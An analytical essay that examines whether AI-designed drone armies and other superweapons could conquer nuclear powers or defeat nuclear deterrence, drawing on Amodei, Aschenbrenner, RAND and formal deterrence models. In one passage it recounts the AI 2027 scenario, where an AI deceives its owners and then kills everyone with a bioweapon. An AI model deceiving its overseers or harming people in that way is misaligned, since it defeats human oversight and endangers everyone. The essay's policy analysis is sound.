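# Autonomous superweapons, conquest and nuclear deterrence

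## What the claim says and what nuclear deterrence rests on

Autonomous superweapons are hypothetical weapons that would let one state defeat any rival that lacks them, with artificial intelligence (AI) doing much of the designing and most of the fighting. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a very large force of armed drones and robots. In the kind of war they worry about, a state with far better AI than anyone else would build millions of drones and send them into a nuclear-armed rival's territory. The drones would destroy the rival's air defences and then its army, and would stay to watch the streets and kill anyone who organised resistance. The rival's government would have nuclear missiles throughout, but either could not or would not fire them.

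Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such a force in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, with capable AI steering each one and still more capable AI coordinating them all, and thinks they could be "an unbeatable army".

That picture contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The conquest claim is that autonomous forces could defeat a country's military and then hold the country. The impunity claim is that the victim's nuclear weapons would not prevent the conquest.

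Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what would happen if only the conquest claim were true. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) The state that got AGI first could win proxy wars almost at will, because nuclear powers do not, by convention, threaten each other with nuclear weapons over third countries. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The threat would be more credible against an invasion of the United States itself. On their account, a country that lost the AI race would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

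Suppose that only the impunity claim is true, so a state can disable everyone else's nuclear weapons but cannot conquer anyone with its drones, because they cannot hold a hostile city. Goldstein and Salib think this state could still demand tribute from the others by threatening to annihilate them, since it would have the only working nuclear arsenal. They also complain that most discussion of military AGI leaves out nuclear deterrence, which amounts to arguing for the conquest claim while assuming the impunity claim.

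### Denial, punishment and the second strike

Deterring a state means persuading it not to do something it might want to do. RAND's *What Deters and Why* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack would fail, usually because the defender has forces good enough to stop it. Deterrence by punishment convinces the attacker that, even if the attack succeeded, the harm it suffered would outweigh the gains. A machine army that could overrun any country would defeat deterrence by denial, at least where it relies on ordinary troops and aircraft. Deterrence by punishment would remain, because a nuclear-armed state can still destroy its enemy's cities after losing every battle on its own soil.

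Both kinds of deterrence depend on what the would-be attacker believes. The RAND researchers stress that a defender's preparations matter only through their effect on those beliefs. So an attacker that wrongly believed it had a superweapon would be just as undeterred as one that had it. An attacker that had one but had serious doubts about it might hold back.

To deter an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it", Wohlstetter (1958) wrote in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Many people in the 1950s assumed that a handful of hydrogen bombs was enough to make a country safe. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter calculated that the chance of one of those bombers surviving the attack would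 be about one in a million, even if the Americans scattered them in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater.

Strategists call this a second-strike capability: the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two states both have one, neither can gain by attacking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Wohlstetter was too pessimistic in expecting a second-strike capability to be hard to achieve in the 1960s. He doubted that two missiles then in development, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, would guarantee it. As The Defense Post (2024) recounts, the United States deployed both from 1960 onwards and soon had a force that could survive a Soviet attack and retaliate.

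The ability to launch a second strike does not protect a country from every kind of pressure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said that the outcome of a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run the greater risk of escalation. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States loses its leverage when an issue matters enough to the Russians. The protection is strongest for a state's territory and the survival of its government. A machine invasion would threaten both, so the impunity claim is hard to defend there, although whether leaders would carry out a threat to retaliate is a separate problem in deterrence theory.

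### Where the weapons are

States protect their retaliatory weapons in four main ways. Submarines hide in the ocean for months at a time. Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles, move between hiding places. Silos are underground shafts protected by concrete and by their large number. Bombers can take off before an attack arrives if their crews get enough warning.

The mix differs a good deal from country to country. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give these estimates for January 2026:

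| State | Military stockpile | For submarines | For land-based missiles | For aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 928 | 1,092 (silo and mobile) | 586 (heavy bombers only) |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,895 | 800 (silo) | 1,005 |
| China | 620 | 72 | 509 (silo and mobile) | 20 |
| France | 290 | 240 | none | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 104 | 48 |
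| Pakistan | 170 | none yet | 126 | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| North Korea | about 60 | none yet | up to 60 | none known |

The rows do not all add up, because several states keep spare warheads in storage and Russia has about 1,794 more for shorter-range weapons. Britain relies entirely on submarines, and France almost entirely. Russia and China have many mobile launchers. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven past their homes.

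Stockpile totals overstate what would survive a surprise attack, sometimes by a lot. Britain normally has a single submarine at sea, with about 40 warheads, so an attacker who struck without warning would have to find only one vessel. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, and Kristensen and Korda think perhaps 34 were deployed with its forces in January 2026. The United States has about 970 warheads deployed on a dozen or so submarines, or roughly 80 to 100 on each, so missing even one submarine would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

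Silos, unlike submarines, are hard to destroy but cannot move. Partly for this reason, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to fire at short notice. This allows launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. China appears to be moving towards the same posture. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals may be the wish to keep a secure second strike as rivals improve their own weapons and defences. Anyone trying to escape retaliation therefore has to overcome arsenals that are still changing.

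### Four ways to escape retaliation

Wohlstetter broke the retaliating side's job into six hurdles. Its forces must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. An attacker has to make at least one of these impossible. Lalwani and Winter-Levy list three ways to do it:

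- **Destroy the weapons.** A counterforce strike aims at the enemy's nuclear weapons and not at its cities. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate, it is a disarming first strike, or in the older jargon a "splendid" one. The attacker would have to locate every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and bomber, and hit them all at nearly the same time.
- **Disable the nuclear command network.** This is the set of sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. If the order never arrives, intact missiles may stay where they are.
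- **Intercept the missiles.** With good enough defences the victim could launch and still fail to do much damage.

An attacker could combine these methods, and each would then have to achieve less. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on the command network might only need to give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers. Missile defence also gets easier if few missiles are left to shoot down. Lalwani thinks that American defences would probably stop a lone intercontinental missile, but that their success rate would fall steeply against a barrage.

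Strategists disagree about how much of an enemy's nuclear arsenal an attack must destroy to be worthwhile. Most academics think destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be close to pointless, since the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. The rival view, known as damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. It holds that a state should destroy as many enemy weapons as possible even if some will survive, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question that no technology can settle. An AI-equipped state whose leaders would accept the loss of two cities could act with a much less effective weapon than one whose leaders would accept none.

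The remaining possibility is that an attacker leaves the victim's arsenal alone and avoids provoking its use. Amodei raises this when he considers whether nuclear weapons would stop an AI-equipped conqueror. He writes that a state could perhaps take over another using only AI surveillance and AI propaganda, so that there would never be a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. He presents this only as a possibility and allows that deterrence may still hold.

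Winter-Levy grants that new technologies might "route around" nuclear weapons but is sceptical. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they cannot make it give way on things it cares about. Sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations have a poor record against nuclear-armed states. That record doesn't include anything like the persuasion Amodei has in mind, so it doesn't rule out his scenario. But his scenario has little to do with the war described at the start. Millions of drones crossing a border would give a government about as clear a moment to respond as it could get, unless the attacker sent them only after the victim's institutions had stopped resisting.

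### Dominance with and without a working deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that a superweapon might bring. Subnuclear dominance is overwhelming military superiority that leaves rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. Examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Strategic monopoly is superiority so great that rivals' deterrents no longer work, leaving those rivals subject to the winner's will. A "transparent ocean", in which submarines had nowhere to hide, would be a step towards strategic monopoly. It would come much closer to achieving it against Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, than against Russia or China, which also have missiles on land.

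Hendrycks and colleagues put next-generation drones in the subnuclear group, so people who take superweapons very seriously can still think that a drone army alone would not break nuclear deterrence. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI commentator cited by Goldstein and Salib, predicts that superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, drones could give their owner either a subnuclear advantage or one that overcomes nuclear deterrence, depending on whether the owner could find the enemy's nuclear weapons.

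### Present weapons and the available evidence

Today's drones are much less advanced than this projected force. Strictly, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Amodei says that drone warfare in Ukraine is "not fully autonomous yet" and a tiny fraction of what powerful AI might make possible. The projected force would also differ in size and coordination, and it would need far fewer people to run it. In March, Business Today (2026) reported his warning that one leader might in theory control ten million autonomous drones, whereas human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order.

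Because no such force exists, all the evidence about it is indirect. History has many cases of one side holding a large military lead, but none of those leads came from a force like this. Combat models can be used to estimate what a drone army would achieve, but the results depend mostly on the stated assumptions about cost, range and losses. Current wars provide real data on weapons that people still partly control. Technical studies can show how hard it is to find a submarine, given known physics and known sensors. War games show how players behave when they face no real missiles, and forecasts show what informed people expect.

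The nuclear half of the claim is, if anything, harder to test than the conquest half. A state can try out drones in a small war, but as Winter-Levy points out, it cannot rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine, and testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might well not believe it, and could check only by acting on it.

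For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures on behalf of OpenAI. None was confident they could predict how AI would change the field, partly because present technology may be a poor guide. The OpenAI team asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would then be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life. Nobody knows whether such a speed-up will happen, and neither a study that takes today's sensors as given nor an argument that assumes the speed-up can settle the question.

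## Arguments that AI-built weapons would defeat even nuclear powers

Most people who expect AI to overcome nuclear deterrence begin their argument with AI doing research, and turn to drones and missile defences later. If AI systems can do the work of weapons scientists much faster than humans, the country with the best AI might soon have weapons that its rivals did not expect to face for decades. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and breaks it into three steps: automated AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close, the leader uses its AI to gain a decisive military advantage, and it then neutralises everyone else, by threat or by attack.

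People who hold some version of this view vary widely in confidence. Their arguments also depend on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

### A century of weapons research in ten years

Amadori and colleagues draw heavily on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since become an AI investor. He set out the boldest early version in June 2024. Reduced to premises, it runs:

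1. AI will take over AI research, so a country with a small lead will reach superintelligence while its rivals still have roughly human-level systems.
2. Superintelligent systems working on weapons will get through a century of military progress in less than ten years.
3. Robot factories will turn the new designs into hardware in enormous quantities, including billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.
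4. New sensors will find the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones will sabotage them, and the interceptors will stop anything that still gets launched.
5. The leader can therefore destroy a rival's forces, nuclear ones included, without serious losses.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If AI compresses a hundred years of progress into ten, a country two years ahead would have about a twenty-year lead in technology, which is roughly the lead Aschenbrenner thinks the United States had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But the leader would still have to build the weapons it designed before its rival reacted. Against a rival with 500 missiles, "thousands of interceptors" for each missile would mean at least a million interceptors.

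One version of Aschenbrenner's argument requires fewer factories. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, partly because superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's military. This version avoids most of the manufacturing problem, but it relies almost entirely on hacking to prevent a nuclear launch. He also acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could cause delays.

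*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows how a small lead might grow. In its fictional August 2027, China's best AI project is two months behind the American one. Chinese AI speeds up AI research tenfold and American AI speeds it up twenty-five-fold, so the gap widens each month by fifteen months' worth of progress at the normal pace. China's leaders conclude that small differences in AI now will soon mean critical gaps in military capability.

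Those multipliers are for AI research, where experiments run on computers. Missile research also involves test flights, and there is no particular reason to expect the same multiplier. In the scenario, the hardware comes separately, from a rapid build-up of robots. In one of its two endings, the AI has been deceiving its owners and kills everyone with a bioweapon once it has enough robots. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. If they can't, there might still be superweapons, but no state would gain anything from them.

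### Weapons that would remove the deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious than Aschenbrenner about what AI would produce. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When they wrote the paper, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sells AI to the military. The company's brochure, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, promotes AI agents as a "genuine mission partner". Their argument goes roughly like this:

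1. Thousands of AI copies doing AI research around the clock could fit ten years of AI development into one.
2. If this produced superintelligence, its owner could speed up every kind of military innovation.
3. Some of the resulting weapons might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent.
4. A state that alone had such weapons could impose its will on all the others.

The estimate behind premise 1 assumes that research would speed up far less than the added labour might suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that works at a hundred times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, which equals the labour of a million researchers. They ask what would follow if research overall went only ten times faster.

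The argument then depends on premise 3. They support it with a list of possible weapons but say very little about whether anyone could build them. Their subnuclear group also includes "exotic" devices that would disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Their longer list of weapons that might break deterrence includes the transparent ocean, AI that can pinpoint every mobile launcher, missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation, and a "fog of war machine", which would generate deceptions so elaborate that enemy leaders could not tell what was happening. They also allow for weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

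They themselves note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt in the 1980s to make nuclear missiles obsolete, failed despite heavy investment, and that offence stayed dominant. AI might change that, but they don't explain how. They need an explanation less than Aschenbrenner does, because they mainly want to show why rivals would sabotage a country's bid for superintelligence. Their argument only requires governments to think such a weapon is possible.

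### An unbeatable army and an uncertain deterrent

Amodei starts from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. His argument has these premises:

1. One country's military controls such a system, and no other country has anything equivalent.
2. The system designs better drones than anyone else's, speeds up their manufacture and makes them harder to jam, until the drone force can defeat any army.
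3. Nuclear weapons might not deter the owner of this force.
4. Other countermeasures will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI.
5. The leader's AI helps to build its own successor, so the others may never catch up.

He gives three reasons for premise 3. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. Blinding the satellites would mainly endanger missiles in silos, because it would undermine launch on warning. A submarine crew can still retaliate after the first warheads have landed, provided that an order reaches them.

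Amodei argues that the stakes are too high to count on the deterrent, but he doesn't claim that any of this will work. Premise 3 is therefore easy to defend, since it only has to be possible, but this also limits what he can conclude. His argument gives democracies a reason to worry about falling behind in AI, but it gives a would-be conqueror little reason for confidence, because a conqueror has to be nearly certain that the deterrent will fail. The argument depends more on premise 4. If a country with much weaker AI could protect itself by other means, the drone army would no longer be unbeatable, whatever happened to the submarines.

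Amodei also suggests that a country could take over a rival through surveillance and propaganda instead of a drone invasion, but he doesn't fully explain how. He partly explains the surveillance in a footnote, which says that other countries may be unable to keep the world's most powerful AI out of their computers. For propaganda, he imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and shapes their opinions, but he describes this mostly as something a government does to its own citizens. To use it on a rival, the attacker would need millions of people in the rival country to rely on an AI that the attacker controlled, and the rival's government could ban the product. A covert version might get round a ban, but Amodei doesn't describe one.

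Amodei's argument serves his commercial interests only in part. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, reported that Anthropic had a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of stoking fear to get regulations that suited it. Amodei denies this. He also uses the argument to oppose selling advanced chips to China, and a chip ban would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But according to Business Today, Anthropic refuses to let anyone use its models in fully autonomous lethal weapons, which has caused friction with the Pentagon.

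### A possibility to plan for

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, policy researchers at RAND, make a much weaker claim. It is also the hardest to refute. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put it to a US Senate subcommittee:

1. AGI might plausibly emerge, though when and how are very uncertain.
2. It might suddenly give one state a decisive "wonder weapon", RAND's name for a superweapon.
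3. The consequences would be serious enough that the government should plan for them now.

This argument depends mostly on premise 3, which even someone who thought there was only a one-in-fifty chance of a wonder weapon could accept, because governments plan for many things that probably won't happen. In his spoken summary, Mitre says officials should look for possible pathways to such a weapon and decide in advance what they would do if China got ahead.

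Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is an AI so good at finding holes in enemy cyberdefences that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", completely disabling the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The victim might still have all its nuclear missiles. By the definitions Hendrycks and colleagues use, that would be subnuclear dominance, so Mitre's testimony offers little support for the claim that AI will defeat nuclear powers outright.

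Mitre also lists a separate problem with the idea of a sudden winner. He says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. A later essay by Mitre and Predd, *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, calls the threshold for AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". On that view, a government might not be able to tell when it had won the race.

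### Turning research into hardware

Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments both assume that research can quickly be turned into weapons, as does any argument that relies on the physical weapons listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. There is still some dispute about whether AI will speed up the research itself. Pruet and colleagues contrast the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive, to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI could slow science down if it lets researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories. The OpenAI team thought in February that the case for a speed-up was getting stronger, although there were few measurements. AI systems have since made enough discoveries that it would be rash to dismiss them as researchers, but it is much less clear how quickly anyone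 can build what they design.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case for fast conversion. Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and used to evaluate AI models. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but has cost too much. He relies mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country while its rivals' costs stayed the same. He doesn't assume any progress in robotics.

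His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, mostly on engineers, and 21 or 22 per cent on administration, sales and legal work. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching the rockets.

If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have to pay for making and launching rockets, which accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of their costs. Their total costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to make and launch rockets for about 70 to 80 per cent less. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there, because that budget also includes white-collar work and overpriced components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than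 $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, spread over very few units.

Pimpale's argument is good for satellites but much weaker for drones. A manufacturer that makes a million drones spreads the design cost across all of them, so the cost of each is mostly batteries, motors, explosives and assembly. Cheap engineering doesn't make a battery much cheaper. It could therefore help an attacker find submarines or intercept missiles, but a drone army would still need something like Aschenbrenner's robot factories.

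His numbers are also inconsistent. To show how AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, he supposes that the price of the interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold drop, but he forecasts only a tenfold one. A tenfold drop would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Each side could then cancel the other's spending dollar for dollar, and the richer one would win. That might be enough for the United States against Russia, but against China it looks like it would lead to a very expensive stalemate.

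Delays may matter more than cost. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes two sorts of delay. A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories could slow AI's effect on the economy. Even if superintelligence arrived early, its drones could arrive years later. Amodei also notes, in his definition of powerful AI, that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Armed forces cause delays too. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depended mostly on how well the military could absorb it.

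The leader's advantage depends on how long the weapons take to build compared with the length of its lead. Suppose one country gets superintelligence two years before its rival, then needs three years to build and deploy the weapons. The rival will have had comparable AI for a year before the attack can begin. In that year it only needs to find ways to spoil the attack, not build a matching force. If the leader needs only six months to build and deploy the weapons, the rival is exposed for a year and a half. Aschenbrenner and Amodei each give reasons to expect a fast build, but neither estimates how long it would take.

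The country with the best AI may not be the best at manufacturing. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that the combination of AI, drones and robots could rapidly shift the balance of power towards China unless the United States and Europe change course. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could outbuild the United States in power stations and data centres. If one country led in AI and another in manufacturing, neither would have everything his argument requires.

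### Whether rivals could keep up or manage without

A lead in AI also has to last, and some people who predict one think it would be easy to steal. *AI 2027* describes China stealing the top American model in early 2027, and predicts that no American project will be secure against government spies by that year. Aschenbrenner also fears this kind of theft. Both would answer that even a few months matter when AI is improving itself. But the claim that the leader will pull permanently ahead is hard to reconcile with the claim that its main rival can steal the model that put it ahead.

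Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's bioweapon attack would be far from certain to succeed if both sides had AI superpowers. The same question about the defender's AI applies to a drone invasion, because assuming that only the attacker's AI improves presupposes the outcome.

Amodei expects critics to say that drones can fight drones and that cyberdefence will improve along with cyberattack. He replies that such defences will help only countries whose AI is about as good as the attacker's, because other countries could not match the attacker's drones in quality or quantity.

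He is probably right about contests in which both sides use the same kind of technology. A drone fleet designed by much better AI should usually beat one designed by worse AI, and the same goes for software that attacks and defends networks. But doubters point out that a defender can instead use cheap, simple measures that need no AI. It can hang nets over a road to catch small drones, park dummy launchers beside the real ones, and spread its forces out so that no single strike destroys many of them.

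Some cyberdefences are just as simple. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* includes the argument that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap, which means keeping a computer physically disconnected from outside networks. That is a little too strong, because the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is thought to have crossed an air gap on a USB drive. Still, someone had to get the drive inside, and hacking skill doesn't solve that problem.

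AI that can tell real missile launchers from decoys would reduce the number of weapons an attacker needs, but it could still miss some launchers. Imagine a country with 100 mobile missile launchers and 900 dummies. An attacker that can't tell them apart needs 1,000 weapons, if each weapon destroys one target. With an AI that recognises 95 per cent of the real launchers and mistakes only 10 per cent of the dummies for real ones, the attacker would target 95 launchers and 90 dummies. It would need only 185 weapons, but five launchers with nuclear missiles would survive. If its weapons are cheap enough, the attacker could hit all 1,000 targets instead, but it would have to know where all of them are, which dispersal is meant to prevent.

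Simple countermeasures help most when only a few of the defender's assets need to survive, as with a nuclear arsenal. They help much less in defending a country, because nobody can put a net over every power station, factory and street, and a population can't stay dispersed for long. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger on conquest than on escaping nuclear retaliation. The drone army might well beat a technologically backward opponent in the field while some of that opponent's missiles survived under camouflage.

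Amodei agrees in a footnote that nuclear-armed democracies should make their arsenals harder to attack, but adds that nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it. That is fair, but it makes his position very hard to test, because he can answer any proposed defence by imagining an AI clever enough to beat it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a more practical conclusion from the same uncertainty. They think the belief that whoever gets AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to develop ways to counter fast-changing AI weapons and to make its AI industry more resilient. Their plan assumes that useful countermeasures exist, although it doesn't depend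 on a forecast of who will be ahead.

In another footnote, Amodei suggests that even if the victim's missiles survived, the attacker might decide that the victim was bluffing. A drone swarm could be worse than an ordinary invasion but less terrible than a nuclear attack, and he isn't sure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons against a swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering the country.

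## Deterrence theory: would a nuclear threat stop an invasion by machines?

If all the victim's nuclear weapons survive and its leaders can still fire them, Amodei's worry that an attacker might call their bluff is a version of a problem strategists have argued about since the 1950s. Once the drones have crossed the border, firing the missiles would destroy the attacker's cities, the attacker would fire back, and millions of people who might have lived under occupation would die. If carrying out the threat would only make things worse, the attacker has a reason not to believe it.

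Strategists call this the credibility problem. It is mildest when a government expects an invader to destroy its state and kill its people, because it then gives up very little by retaliating. If it would otherwise lose only an island, it gives up almost everything. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) states the usual view that, unless its existence is at stake, no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent that can strike back, because doing so would be close to suicide.

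### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how a nuclear threat could succeed even if nobody would deliberately carry it out. He called it "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling 1980). In his best-known illustration, retold by the History News Network, two people stand tied together at the edge of a cliff, and whoever holds out until the other gives in wins a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can start dancing near the edge, and the other then has to decide how long to stay tied to someone who might slip. Contests of this kind are called brinkmanship.

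A war between nuclear powers could turn nuclear in many ways that neither government planned. A warning system might malfunction when everyone expects an attack. A local commander might fire without permission. The invader might bomb a communications centre that also serves the nuclear forces, leading the victim to conclude that it was about to lose its arsenal. Bowen (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, recalls that a Soviet submarine crew nearly used a nuclear torpedo against American ships during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was trying to take back his commanders' authority to use such weapons.

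The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded that military superiority matters less than it seems to. A state that could win a conventional (non-nuclear) war may still be unable to keep it conventional. The outcome then depends on resolve, or willingness to risk disaster, as in Winter-Levy's account. That should favour a country under invasion, since its leaders presumably care more about their own capital than the invader does.

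### How much risk is enough

Take an attacker that would gain 10 from a successful invasion and lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange, in whatever units its leaders care about. Assume that it is certain to win the conventional war. If the chance of nuclear retaliation is *q*, the invasion is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000 × *q*. This reaches zero when *q* is 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. At any higher risk, the attacker does better by staying at home. More generally, the break-even risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss:

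| What the attacker would gain | What it would lose in a nuclear exchange | Risk at which invading stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% |

In the original example, the attacker has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the victim won't retaliate and that no accident will cause a nuclear strike, so the victim can deter an invasion without persuading anyone that it would probably retaliate. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a government whose capital is filling up with hostile machines.

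The table also shows what could weaken deterrence. An attacker that expected to dominate the world permanently might put its gain at 1,000 and invade despite a 40 per cent risk. Missile defences that cut the attacker's losses to 100 would raise the risk it could accept from 1 to 9 per cent. The example also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by staying at home, so a leader who feared that a rival was about to overtake him would accept more risk than the table shows.

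An invasion that killed few people would change the victim's calculation more than the attacker's. Suppose a nuclear exchange would also do the victim 1,000 units of harm. If the invader means to massacre the population, losing the war might do 900 units of harm. Retaliating would then add only 100, and anger or a sense of duty might easily outweigh that. If the machines are under orders to kill almost nobody, losing might do 100 units of harm, and retaliating would add 900. A humane invasion would therefore be harder to deter than a brutal one, at least by the threat of deliberate retaliation.

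This reasoning treats the invaded country as a single person. In practice, the country's leaders decide whether to launch, and even the gentlest conquest has to remove them from power. Leaders who expect prison or execution while their citizens go on living much as before may have less reason than those citizens to prefer surrender.

### Whether an unbeatable army raises the risk

In the standard account of brinkmanship, the strength of each side's army hardly matters. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, changed this by assuming a trade-off between power and risk. In his model, the challenger first decides how much force to use. More force makes the challenger more likely to win, but also increases the danger that the fighting will turn nuclear. The defender then decides how much nuclear risk to create. Schram (2025, appendix) compares that decision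 to raising the alert level of a country's forces during a conflict.

Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If that holds for machines, a state with ten million drones might dare to send only a small part of them against a determined nuclear power.

Powell's model also formalizes the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. Snyder argued that when two states both have a secure second strike, and know it, they feel freer to start a conventional war because neither expects the other to escalate to nuclear weapons. In Powell's model, a sharper trade-off between power and risk makes very violent conflict less likely and low-level conflict more likely. An AI-equipped state that faced an intact arsenal might therefore make many small attacks instead of a full invasion.

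Schram disputes one of Powell's assumptions, and the dispute matters a great deal for machine armies. Powell assumes that adding forces always adds nuclear risk. Schram argues that overwhelming force can reduce it, because a short war leaves less time for accidents. In his model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + *α* / (*p*(1 − *p*))),

where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which the fighting tends to turn nuclear, and *α* sets how quickly conventional fighting reaches a decision. For one of his graphs Schram sets *n* at 0.04 and *α* at 0.1. With those values, a war between equals has a 9 per cent chance of going nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the figure drops to 3.5 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is only 0.4 per cent.

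An attacker willing to accept a 1 per cent risk would start only the third war. The owner of a superweapon could win before the war turned nuclear, which is probably the best theoretical reason to think that such a weapon could get past a nuclear deterrent without destroying any missiles.

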